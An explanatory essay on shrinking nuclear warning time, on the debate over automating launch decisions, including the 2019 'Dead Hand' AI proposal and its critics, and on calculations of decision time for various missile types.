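# Shrinking decision time and the pressure to remove human decision points from military systems

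## What a human decision point is and how it can be removed

Many military procedures contain a human decision point, a step that cannot proceed until an authorised person decides that it should. For example, an air-defence officer approves a shot, or a president chooses whether to answer a nuclear attack. Warning time is the interval between detecting an attack and the first impact. Decision time is what remains of that interval after assessing the attack, conferring about it and reserving enough time to send orders. Faster missiles shorten warning time, attacks on warning networks can cause confusion that uses up part of it, and automated weapons may move faster than a person can follow. Some strategists conclude that machines will have to take over decisions that people now make. Their critics reply that a state can often arrange its forces so that it does not have to decide so fast.

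Judging that dispute requires knowing where people now make decisions in a military process and what would count as taking a decision away from them. The American procedure for a nuclear alert is a good first example because much of it is public.

### From detection to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, people, rules and links through which a state sends warnings and orders to its nuclear forces. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count more than 250 components in the American system. They describe its governing requirement as "always/never", meaning that crews must always be able to carry out a president's launch order and that no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order.

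If an adversary fires a missile at the United States, satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to three command centres: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian body in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the system automatically generates an alert when the data cross a preset threshold, but only if two independent kinds of sensor, such as a satellite and a ground radar, have picked up the threat. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes a looser sequence, in which the president may hear of the attack, and could even order a launch, before the radars have reported.

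At the first human decision point in the chain, a person makes a factual judgment about whether the signals amount to a real attack. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, the assessment combines sensor data with the NORAD commander's judgment of whether the data are valid. Officers also check by voice with the sensor sites.

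Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers then confer, bringing in more and more senior people until, if necessary, the president joins the call. In a sudden, massive attack, the commander of Strategic Command or the officer in charge of the Pentagon centre would probably skip the intermediate steps. Either way, somebody has to judge that the event deserves the president's attention.

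The Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for the US Congress, says the president needs nobody's agreement to order a strike, and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Advisers can only brief and recommend. This sole authority is partly a safeguard, and Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations counts it among the measures against rogue commanders and mistakes by launch crews. The president can pick a strike from a book of prepared options, ask planners for a new one if time allows, or wait. A code on a card that the president carries proves the president's identity to the command centre.

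Officers there use software to convert the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, then broadcast it. Launch crews compare its codes with codes from a locked safe. Five crews of two officers share control of a squadron of fifty land-based missiles in silos, and each crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys. Two votes launch the missiles, even if the other three crews refuse. On a submarine, four officers must take part in a launch. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

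People thus act at every stage after detection, but only the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The crews must check that the order is genuine, and military law obliges them to refuse an illegal one, but the procedure gives them little opportunity to ask whether it is wise. Planners even express the crews' part as a reliability figure. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) reproduces Strategic Command's definition of this figure as the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything necessary to launch. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, described the whole system as "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debating the decision.

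### How a decision point disappears

The simplest way to remove a decision point is to automate the step, so that the process no longer waits for a person. With an alert threshold, for example, once engineers have settled what heat signature or trajectory counts as suspicious, no operator has to decide whether a given signal deserves an alert. People still use judgment when they choose the threshold, but they do so in advance and for all future signals at once.

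Under predelegation, a head of state gives lower commanders advance permission to use weapons in stated circumstances without a further order. A person still decides whether to use the weapons, but that person is a commander rather than the head of state. Knight-Boyle writes that from the 1960s until 1992 the NORAD commander held such authority over low-yield nuclear weapons for the defence of American and Canadian territory, under severe restrictions, and could use it only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders.

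A subtler change replaces approval with a veto, so that an action no longer waits for a person to say yes but goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. The American Patriot air-defence system has an automatic mode of this kind, in which the computer engages targets it has classed as hostile while an operator watches and can stop it. Writers on autonomous weapons describe a person who must approve each action as "in the loop", one who can only veto it as "on the loop", and one who has no part in it as "out of the loop". These terms are useful but coarse. Cortino and Murphy note that the United States, in its contribution to a 2024 United Nations report, objected that "human in the loop" obscures how autonomous weapons work, because many systems already in common use involve very little human interaction.

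A default resembles a veto in that the action goes ahead unless someone intervenes, but nobody needs to be watching. The supervisor of a Patriot battery, who holds a veto, can at least see the engagement they are failing to stop. Under a default, the action follows at a set time or on a set condition, so silence has the same effect as consent. For example, a retaliation system might launch its missiles after six hours without a signal from headquarters. The designers would want that launch if an enemy had destroyed headquarters, but the system would also launch if a cable had failed, without anyone choosing to launch that day.

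A deadline can also remove a human decision point in practice by leaving too little time for judgment, even if the written procedure still requires a person to decide. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that a president facing incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Ronald Reagan, who put the figure at six minutes, wondered in his memoirs how anyone could apply reason at such a time.

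### Present, but without a real choice

Having a person in the loop is therefore a poor test, on its own, of whether a person makes the decision. Someone can sign, turn a key or say yes by telephone after circumstances have already settled the matter. How far they have settled it depends a good deal on what would happen if that person chose to wait.

American planning has long included the option to launch under attack, which means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an incoming attack and before it lands. "Launch on warning" usually means the same thing. The idea is nearly as old as the missiles. In mid-1959 Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, observed that sensors able to see a Soviet launch would give the United States time to ready its own missiles "so that they can be fired before they are destroyed". The quotation comes from the National Security Archive, a research group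 that publishes declassified American records. Further records posted by the National Security Archive (2019) show that successive administrations kept a prompt-launch approach despite persistent criticism, including from a White House adviser.

The alternative is a ride-out posture, a plan to absorb the attack and then retaliate with whatever survives. It depends on a survivable second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that an enemy cannot expect to destroy in a first attack, such as missiles on hidden submarines. Silos cannot be moved and an enemy knows where they are, so a president who waits may lose the missiles inside them.

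Analysts disagree about how this affects the president's choice. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, and his co-author Tom Collina, both quoted by Knight-Boyle, hold that American policy pushes a president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, insists in a study that a president always has the option to hold fire, gather more information and deliberate, though it adds that in certain circumstances holding fire may leave the country worse off. Neither side denies that a president can wait; they disagree about how much harm waiting could do. If waiting would mean losing some silo missiles while the submarines remained able to retaliate, a president could accept the loss. If it might mean losing the ability to respond at all, most people in the president's position would feel that they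 had no choice but to launch, even if the procedure allowed them to wait.

Time pressure also affects the officers around the president. Knight-Boyle reports that when a president unexpectedly calls the Pentagon and asks for a nuclear strike, the officers who take the call can ask what is going on, convene advisers and refuse the order if it is illegal. Kehler said that he would have begun by asking his own operations centre why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. When missiles are incoming, the procedure is very similar and the officers have the same legal duties, but they have almost no time to carry them out and little room for judgment.

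AI can also reduce a person's choice by shaping the information they use to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events, since intelligence and surveillance systems outside the nuclear chain feed into it. Shanahan expects the danger to grow in a crisis because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. A leader who sees one assessment, with no means of questioning it and no time to ask for another, can do little more than approve it.

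### Minutes and seconds

A crew using point defence, the short-range weapons that protect the ship itself, has far less time to decide than a president. A subsonic anti-ship missile covers about 300 metres a second, so if radar first detects it at the horizon, 20 kilometres away, the crew has a little over a minute. If the missile gets within reach of a last-ditch gun, roughly 1.5 kilometres, five seconds remain. Nobody can study a track and approve a shot in that time, least of all against several missiles at once. Navies therefore move the human decision from approving each shot to switching the weapon to automatic. Someone with authority does this after judging that the threat is serious and that friendly aircraft are unlikely to stray into the line of fire. The machine then handles each missile.

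Missile warning for troops in a region, which the American military calls theater warning, falls between the two. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that covers both theater warning and warning of attack on North America (NUDET is short for nuclear detonation). Some of the rules may have changed since. The instruction requires unambiguous warning of an attack on North America. For regional missiles, which have short flight times, it puts speed ahead of certainty and accepts more false reports. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a theater warning message, to prevent accidental release. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce that to one.

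So the same organisation, using many of the same satellites, gives up a human check for regional warnings but guards against error in warnings of an attack on North America. Speed explains part of the difference, but the consequences of a mistake explain more. A false regional warning sends soldiers into shelters for nothing, while a false warning of an attack on North America could start a nuclear war. Delay also matters more in some cases than in others. A ship's crew must fire at an incoming missile before it hits, whereas retaliation can come hours or days after an attack, provided that some of the weapons, and someone with the authority to order their use, have survived.

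## The argument that shorter warning requires automation

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that the United States could no longer count on its president having hours or days before retaliating. It suggested that the country might therefore need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". "Dead Hand" is the Western nickname for Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. Lowther and McGiffin, both American specialists in nuclear deterrence, had recently designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force. Their article appeared in the online magazine War on the Rocks in August 2019 and drew replies for months.

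### The 2019 proposal

Lowther and McGiffin begin by describing how warning time has shrunk. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. A land-based intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes, and a submarine-launched one about 15. They argue that newer weapons leave even less time, and quote a RAND engineer who says that a hypersonic cruise missile may strike six minutes after launch. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a ballistic missile and then steers through the atmosphere, so its target can stay hidden until the last seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout routes to avoid radar. An enemy might fire such missiles at the command system first, leaving the president without the means to give an order or the time to consider one.

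They divide the president's task into detecting an attack, deciding on a response and directing the forces. Under their proposal, the president would choose a response to each kind of attack in advance, much as engineers set an alert threshold. Artificial intelligence would then detect the attack, pick the approved option that fitted it and send the order. Perimeter, by most accounts, passed authority to officers in a bunker after a nuclear explosion. Field (2019) pointed out in *Strangelove redux*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the American system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat, so it would not necessarily wait for a detonation.

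The article also considers three other responses to shorter warning. First, the United States could build a much stronger second-strike force, for instance by moving land-based missiles from silos to roads and railways, and plan to absorb a first strike. Lowther and McGiffin object that this would mean the deaths of many Americans, the possible loss of the leadership, and a radical change to a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. Second, the country could improve its intelligence and strike first when an enemy seemed about to attack. They call this antithetical to American values, though perhaps more acceptable than the destruction of American society. Third, it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they too had little time and would negotiate. They explain the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles this way, but concede that the approach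 fails if one power, such as China, does not take part. Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, told Motherboard that handing nuclear command to AI was not even the worst idea in the article.

They do not fully reject these alternatives, and they make modest claims for AI. They note that a program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but that nuclear war allows no such practice. They say AI might relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree", and they call the country's choice among the options "not our primary concern".

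Seven weeks later Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had misrepresented his argument, since AI was only one of four possibilities. But he still argued that time pressure could turn "detect, decide, direct" into "decide, detect, direct", in which case "AI will play a role".

### Four premises

Neither article sets out the reasoning step by step. It can be rebuilt as four claims:

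1. An attack now leaves less warning time than people need to assess it, confer and decide.
2. The order to retaliate has to go out within that time, because afterwards there may be nobody to give it or no way to send it.
3. A machine would make the decision well enough.
4. Rivals will automate if the United States does not.

The conclusion that a machine has to decide depends on all of the first three claims. If people have enough time, they can decide for themselves. If the order can wait, they can decide after the missiles land, however short the warning was. And if the machine would decide badly, a country short of time might do better to accept some risk that its retaliation would fail. The claim about rivals gives someone who already accepts the others a reason to hurry, but it cannot make up for a failure in any of them. If Russia automated its retaliation overnight, for example, an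 American president would still have as many minutes to decide as the day before.

The argument also needs a standard for how reliable an automatic system must be. Such a system might prevent some attacks by convincing an enemy that retaliation was certain, and it might start some wars by launching on a false alarm. If the two kinds of war would be about equally bad, the system is worth having only if it prevents more wars than it starts. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is one in a thousand each year and automation would halve it. The system's chance of launching by mistake must then stay below one in two thousand a year, and confirming that would take thousands of years of ordinary operation. The standard is stricter for a country whose existing forces already deter well, because automation has fewer attacks left to prevent.

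### What the critics answered

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, gave the fullest reply in *Whither Skynet* (2019), arguing that the new weapons had changed little. Over a long distance a glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more time, though less certainty about where it will land. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast threaten Washington, but Soviet submarines could have fired such missiles during the Cold War. Lowther answered that the new weapons did pose a substantial threat, but gave no flight times.

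Lowther and McGiffin write that a president may have at most six minutes to decide, but Reagan gave the same number for his own presidency in the 1980s. If he was right, the weapons of the 2010s had not yet shortened the decision time. Many people nonetheless accept that it has shrunk. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, published by the Irregular Warfare Center in 2026, argues that Russian hypersonic and anti-satellite weapons have left less time for a deliberate human decision than at any point since the Cold War.

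Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, disputed the claim that retaliation cannot wait. He told Field that a country with secure second-strike forces can probably cope with changes in speed because it can always retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike means a first one has already landed. That is true, but a prompt launch would not stop the warheads already in flight. It could save missiles in their silos, and perhaps destroy weapons the enemy had held back, but the cities under attack would be hit either way. Only deterrence protects them, and it requires an enemy to expect retaliation, whether in ten minutes or the next day.

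Lowther's better argument is that both the peacetime command network and the smaller one built to survive an attack could fail before the president had given an order. O'Brien's remedies are mobile command posts, spare infrastructure, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and a "letter of last resort", a leader's instructions to a submarine commander in case the leadership is destroyed. Such a letter is also a decision made in advance, but a person opens it after the attack, when nobody has to judge from a radar track whether the attack is real.

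Critics also questioned the machine's judgment. Horowitz noted that no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so engineers would have to train a warning algorithm entirely on simulated data. O'Brien addressed the comparison with Go, where both players can see every stone. In a crisis, an enemy would feed false information to the sensors and then start destroying them. Launching in response to strange data would be dangerous, but a system that tolerated such data might miss a real attack. *Bad Idea*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, grants that Lowther and McGiffin may be right about the problem but rejects their solution. It asks what level of confidence would be high enough for a nuclear launch, 95 per cent or 99.

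Lowther replied that people make mistakes too, and that the United States has avoided nuclear accidents through layers of checks, which an AI system would also have. He expected AI to overcome its 2019 limits, and he was right. Objections based on that year's software errors, such as mistakes in facial recognition, are weaker now. But better software does not provide records of real nuclear attacks or stop an enemy from deceiving the sensors. Layers of machine checks could be fast, but they help only if they do not all depend on the same deceived sensors.

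Lowther claimed that Russia and China have no moral qualms to hold them back. Christopher Ford, writing in the New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* in 2026, thinks national leaders would be especially unwilling to give a computer the launch decision, though he admits that Perimeter is a counterexample. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, expected rivals to put new kinds of AI into their command systems and thought that America had to respond, but not with a dead hand. They identified 99 parts of the American system from public sources and judged about 39 per cent of them plausible places for deep learning, mostly in jobs such as signal processing and communications. A country can therefore keep up with its rivals in much of this technology and still leave the launch decision to a person.

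Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) reports that Shanahan, who then directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, answered "No. We do not" when asked about the article at a conference. He described himself as a strong supporter of military AI but made an exception for nuclear command, because the technology was immature and needed long testing.

### Threats that an enemy believes

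A state might automate its nuclear response to make its threats more believable, a reason that has little to do with speed. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power would usually be suicidal, so the enemy may doubt that any leader would do it. An automatic launch would not depend on a leader's willingness. Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of Cold War deterrence theory, imagined a "little black box" that would launch automatically. According to a later article in War on the Rocks, he reasoned that the more automatic the response, the less an enemy gains by testing the other side's resolve.

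Automated retaliation is proposed for speed, when people would retaliate but cannot do so in time, and for credibility, when they have the time but might not go through with it. A system built for speed can be secret, and people can keep the power to stop it. A system built for credibility has to be public, and it frightens an enemy less if a leader can switch it off. The Soviet Perimeter system did not fit the description of a system built for credibility. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that the Soviet Union kept it secret from the Americans, and that former Soviet officers said it was meant to take pressure off their own leaders when warnings were ambiguous.

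*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested the credibility idea with survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

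Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether Britain should join in crossing it. The experimenters ran the survey three times, and in the second and third runs they dropped a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which weakened the contrast between the versions. Members of the public read one version each. The few members of parliament who took part read both in random order.

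| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Belief that Russia would launch | 12.3 points higher with automation | higher with automation | about 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | lower with automation | lower, but not significantly | about 9 points lower with automation |
| Fear of an accidental launch | over 13 points higher with automation | higher with automation | no significant difference |

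In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read about the automatic threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the human one. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz had also predicted that an automatic threat would make Russia seem more menacing, raise support for military spending and reduce support for nuclear disarmament. They found no significant effect on any of the three, possibly because a nuclear threat of either kind had already pushed opinion close to its limit. They did not ask the MPs these questions.

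In theory, automation makes a threat more believable, and that belief makes people back down. The results from parliament are hard to reconcile with this, because the MPs were more inclined to back down when the threat was automated (a difference of ten or eleven of the 117) but did not find it any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Either is possible, but they offered these explanations after seeing the result, and the sample is small. The MPs also read both versions, which may have drawn their attention to the difference between them.

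The scenario also removed the hardest problem, proving that the automatic system exists, by having intelligence agencies vouch for it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove this because it would be unlikely to share the source code. It would also have a motive to bluff. A state that wants to look committed could announce an automatic launcher and secretly leave a person in charge, whereas a state that truly lacks time to decide would gain nothing from pretending. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that automatic threats can work on an opponent, but no evidence that a president has too little time to decide.

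### What should have happened before

If shorter warning forces states to automate, people should have lost decision points as warning fell from hours to 30 minutes and then to 15 within a few decades, most of all where they had the least time. But by Lowther and McGiffin's own account, the United States built satellites, underwater sensors and long-range radars, and its leaders insisted on keeping a human in the loop for launch decisions. Lowther acknowledges that the command system has adapted to shrinking time for 60 years or more.

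A defender of the argument can reply that earlier cuts in warning time never reached the limit of what people can do, and that the next one will. This is coherent, but it needs a figure for the limit, well below the six minutes Reagan thought he had. Without one, defenders can explain any decade in which people kept the decision by saying the limit was still ahead. If the critics are right, states whose forces can survive an attack will have kept people in charge even as warning shrank, and the states that automated will be those that feared losing their leaders or their weapons, whatever their warning time.

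## How much time missiles leave

Reagan's six minutes came from memory, but missile speeds and the length of the launch procedure provide a check on it. Decision time can be written as a subtraction:

*decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + conferring + sending orders + getting forces away)*

"Getting forces away" covers the minutes a missile needs to leave its silo and climb clear of the incoming explosions. It sets the deadline but applies to few weapons. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) judged in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, that silo missiles are the most likely source of pressure to decide within minutes. Bombers can take off without attacking anything, and submarines on patrol are hard to find. The time budget therefore shows only whether a president could launch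 the silo missiles before enemy warheads reach them.

### Filling in the budget

An intercontinental missile takes 30 to 35 minutes to fly 9,000 to 10,000 km. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) describes the American response using a timeline by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer. Satellites detect the rocket plume about a minute after launch. By the fourth minute, warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. If the answer is medium or high, officers spend about five minutes reaching the president and whichever advisers they can find. A one-minute briefing follows. Radars confirm the attack at around minute 10, and the president then has about seven minutes to deliberate, until about minute 17.

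A president could probably wait a little longer than that. According to a 1975 RAND report posted by the National Security Archive, Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) gives similar figures: a couple of minutes to send the order, a little over a minute for the crews' checklist, and as many as 400 missiles out of their silos within five minutes. If the whole sequence takes seven minutes, the president can safely decide as late as about minute 23, which leaves 13 minutes for the decision. The shorter estimate presumably includes a margin for poor telephone connections and warheads that arrive early.

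Other estimates vary widely because analysts subtract different steps. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, estimate 18 to 28 minutes, but they deduct only the launch process, so their figure includes the time needed for warning and conferring. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, deducts the time needed to establish that the attack is real and leaves the president two or three minutes at best. Blair estimates that the president would have six minutes or less in some situations.

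Blair estimates that a missile fired from a submarine near the coast would arrive in about 15 minutes. The American steps up to the end of the briefing take ten minutes and launching the silo missiles takes seven more, so a president who followed the full procedure would be two minutes too late. Officers can shorten the procedure. Blair reports that the briefing may last as little as 30 seconds, and that advisers sometimes failed to join the call in exercises and real alerts over the previous decade. If the conference took only one minute, the president would have three minutes to decide.

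A submarine could cut the time further by firing on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than usual. In a 2005 test, an American Trident missile reportedly covered 2,200 km this way in 11 to 12 minutes. *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* (Gronlund and Wright, 1992) found that such flights could take about as long as bombers need to escape and silo missiles need to launch. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged that Soviet planners might move a few submarines closer to American targets but would keep to standard trajectories. Submarines that come close expose themselves to American anti-submarine forces. Soviet leaders had a similar worry about short flight times in 1983, when the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany.

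A missile fired at a neighbouring country can reach its target in less time than the American assessment and conference take. BrahMos, a cruise missile that India developed with Russia, flies at three times the speed of sound, about a kilometre a second, and has a range of 280 km, according to a press article on the website of DRDO, India's military research organisation. At that speed, it covers its full range in less than five minutes.

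The table applies the American steps to all three flights. Pakistan's procedure is surely different, and its leaders may be quicker to reach.

| Minutes | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile from close range | Cruise missile between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Detection and assessment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Conferring and briefing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Orders and getting missiles away | 7 | 7 | 7 |
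| Left for the decision | 13 | −2 | −12 |
| Left if conferring takes one minute | 18 | 3 | −7 |

A negative figure means that a leader cannot follow the procedure and still launch before impact. Even the cruise missile figures are optimistic, because they are based on detection soon after launch.

### What a glide vehicle changes

After launch, a ballistic warhead coasts through space, where almost nothing slows it, while a glide vehicle drops back into the upper atmosphere and uses the air for lift, which also creates drag. Using Pentagon data on test flights, Acton (2015) estimated in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* that the HTV-2, an experimental American glider, gained 2.6 units of lift for each unit of drag.

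Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, used that ratio to simulate a glider and a ballistic warhead of equal mass on identical rockets. Their glider begins its glide ten minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at a height of 49 km and a speed of 6.1 km a second. It slows throughout the glide, and a glider that starts at 6 km a second has lost half its speed after 6,000 km.

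Russia's closest intercontinental missiles are about 7,500 km from Washington. In the next table, the glider's time is calculated from Tracy and Wright's starting values, and the other times are from Wright and Fetter.

| Path over 7,500 km | Height | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ballistic trajectory | peaks at about 1,370 km | about 30 minutes |
| Glide vehicle | about 50 km, then sinking | about 24 minutes |
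| Depressed ballistic trajectory | peaks at about 300 km | about 21 minutes |
| Fractional orbit | 120 km | about 18.5 minutes |

In a fractional orbit, a rocket puts the warhead into low orbit and a small engine brings it down before it has circled the Earth once.

By these figures, a glider arrives several minutes sooner than an intercontinental missile on an ordinary arc, which Tracy and Wright call a modest advantage. It is slower only than a missile on a depressed trajectory. Sceptics often overlook this distinction. O'Brien wrote that a glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021) likewise says that these weapons take longer than existing missiles. A defender of the premise could add that no one outside Russia and China knows of a depressed-trajectory test of a long-range missile by either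 country, so the sceptics are comparing gliders with something that their makers may never have flown. That point is fair but limited, because the same rockets could fly the lower path. The main obstacle is that the warhead would absorb perhaps 50% more heat, and any country able to build an intercontinental glider has solved harder heating problems.

Breaking Defense (2021) pointed out that the HTV-2 last flew in 2011 and that a better glider would change the results. But over 7,500 km, even a glider with no drag would arrive less than two minutes sooner than Tracy and Wright's. A glider could save more time only by starting its glide faster, for instance by losing less speed when it pulls out of its dive into the atmosphere.

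### What radars and satellites detect

Flying low shortens warning more than flying fast does, because the Earth's curvature hides low objects from ground radar. A radar can detect an object at height *h* up to about √(2*Rh*) away, where *R* is the Earth's radius of 6,370 km. A glider at 50 km therefore comes over the horizon about 800 km away. It then has about three minutes left to fly, and in practice less, because it is descending and long-range radars do not scan along the ground. A radar farther forward might detect it earlier, but a glider can steer around a radar whose position is public. Wright and Fetter estimate that the same radars detect an ordinary ballistic warhead from 4,000 to 5,000 km away.

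Infrared satellites can detect a glider's rocket as they would any other. They can then track the glider itself because friction heats it to well over 1,000 kelvin, whereas a ballistic warhead coasting through space is colder than 300 kelvin. American Defense Support Program satellites, first deployed in the 1970s, tracked Iraq's short-range Scud missiles during the 1991 Gulf War, which gives a rough idea of the faintest source they can detect. On that basis, Tracy and Wright calculate that the satellites could follow a glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, about three quarters of its maximum range. A more sensitive modern sensor could follow nearly the whole glide.

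The United States would know within about a minute that something had been launched, but not where it was going. A ballistic warhead's path is fixed when the rocket burns out, and radar can identify the target about 20 minutes before impact. A glider can turn by rolling to one side, and Wright and Fetter give the example of one that could reach targets 1,400 km to either side of its original course. The uncertainty shrinks as the glider slows. By the time Tracy and Wright's glider became too cool for the modern sensor to detect, it could threaten only an area about the size of Pennsylvania. For most of the flight, though, a president might not know whether the weapon was heading for the silos, the capital or another country. Only an attack on the silos, or on the system for sending orders, gives a reason to launch quickly.

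Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders are "unlikely to meaningfully reduce" the time available to respond, and they are right about satellite warning. But Wright and Fetter write that current American doctrine permits a launch under attack only after both satellites and radars have detected the attack. If officers apply that rule strictly, a glider that radar first detects three minutes from its target leaves no time to launch. Under the looser sequence that Knight-Boyle describes, the president could act on satellite data alone. The loss of time therefore comes from the confirmation rule as much as from the weapon, and abandoning the rule would add minutes but increase the risk from false alarms.

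Many writers still hold that the new weapons cut warning sharply. Philip Carrey, in *Speed Over Certainty*, a commentary for the Canadian peace-research group Project Ploughshares, expects warning to fall from about half an hour to less than ten minutes. He does not give a launch distance, on which flight time depends. A hypersonic weapon launched from a few hundred kilometres away would certainly arrive within ten minutes, but so would a short-range ballistic missile. Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, makes a stronger case. He worries less about shorter warning of an intercontinental attack than about hypersonic weapons with conventional warheads, fired early in a regional war at radars and command centres. The country under attack might mistake such strikes for the start of a nuclear attack, even if the gliders were no faster than those Tracy and Wright modelled.

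### Attacks that arrive unannounced

Cruise missiles are slower than ballistic missiles but harder to detect. A subsonic cruise missile needs close to three hours to fly 2,500 km, so by flight time alone it would give leaders longer than any ballistic missile. But it flies low and has no large rocket plume for satellites to spot, and a stealthy one also returns little radar energy. A radar on the ground or on a ship may not detect it until it is 20 to 25 km away, with little more than a minute left. If nobody detects it, there is no warning time at all. Putting a computer in the president's place would not help, because the computer would need the same warning. Radar aircraft and other sensors that look down from above can help by detecting the missile earlier.

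Wright and Fetter describe an attack from orbit that could be just as hard to recognise. An enemy could put several warheads on a satellite launcher and imitate an earlier satellite launch. Russia made 17 space launches in 2025 and China 93, and American analysts quickly classify such launches as harmless. The first sign of attack would be the engine burn that brings the warheads down. In their examples, one launcher aimed at both Washington and Strategic Command in Nebraska leaves seven to nine minutes from that burn. Two launchers, launched hours apart so that their warheads pass over the targets together, leave about three to five. That is too little time to move the president to safety, and perhaps even to tell the president about the attack. As few as five warheads could cover the main command posts.

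Of the weapons that worry American planners, this orbital one comes closest to supporting the premise. But it is hypothetical, and an attack with it would be difficult to carry out. Countries usually announce space launches two or three days ahead, and a test of the re-entering warhead would be hard to hide. Even a successful attack would leave much of the American arsenal intact, so Wright and Fetter think an enemy would try it only if it already expected an American nuclear strike. Automated systems would also have little evidence to act on, since the engine burn might look like a satellite changing its orbit.

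### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In spring 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants linked to Pakistan, which denied involvement. In May India struck what it called terrorist camps, and the fighting grew to include missiles, drones and artillery before a ceasefire on 10 May. India also hit Pakistani military sites, including the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters.

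Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos that India fired at Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* reported the remark, and The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan?* (2025) traced it to a video on X. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, an essay that otherwise takes the danger very seriously, calls the figure unverified. Sanaullah, a former interior minister, had good reason to portray India as reckless. Still, the figure is physically plausible. A missile travelling at a kilometre a second covers 30 to 45 km in that time, which is not far beyond the distance at which ground radar can detect a missile flying very low.

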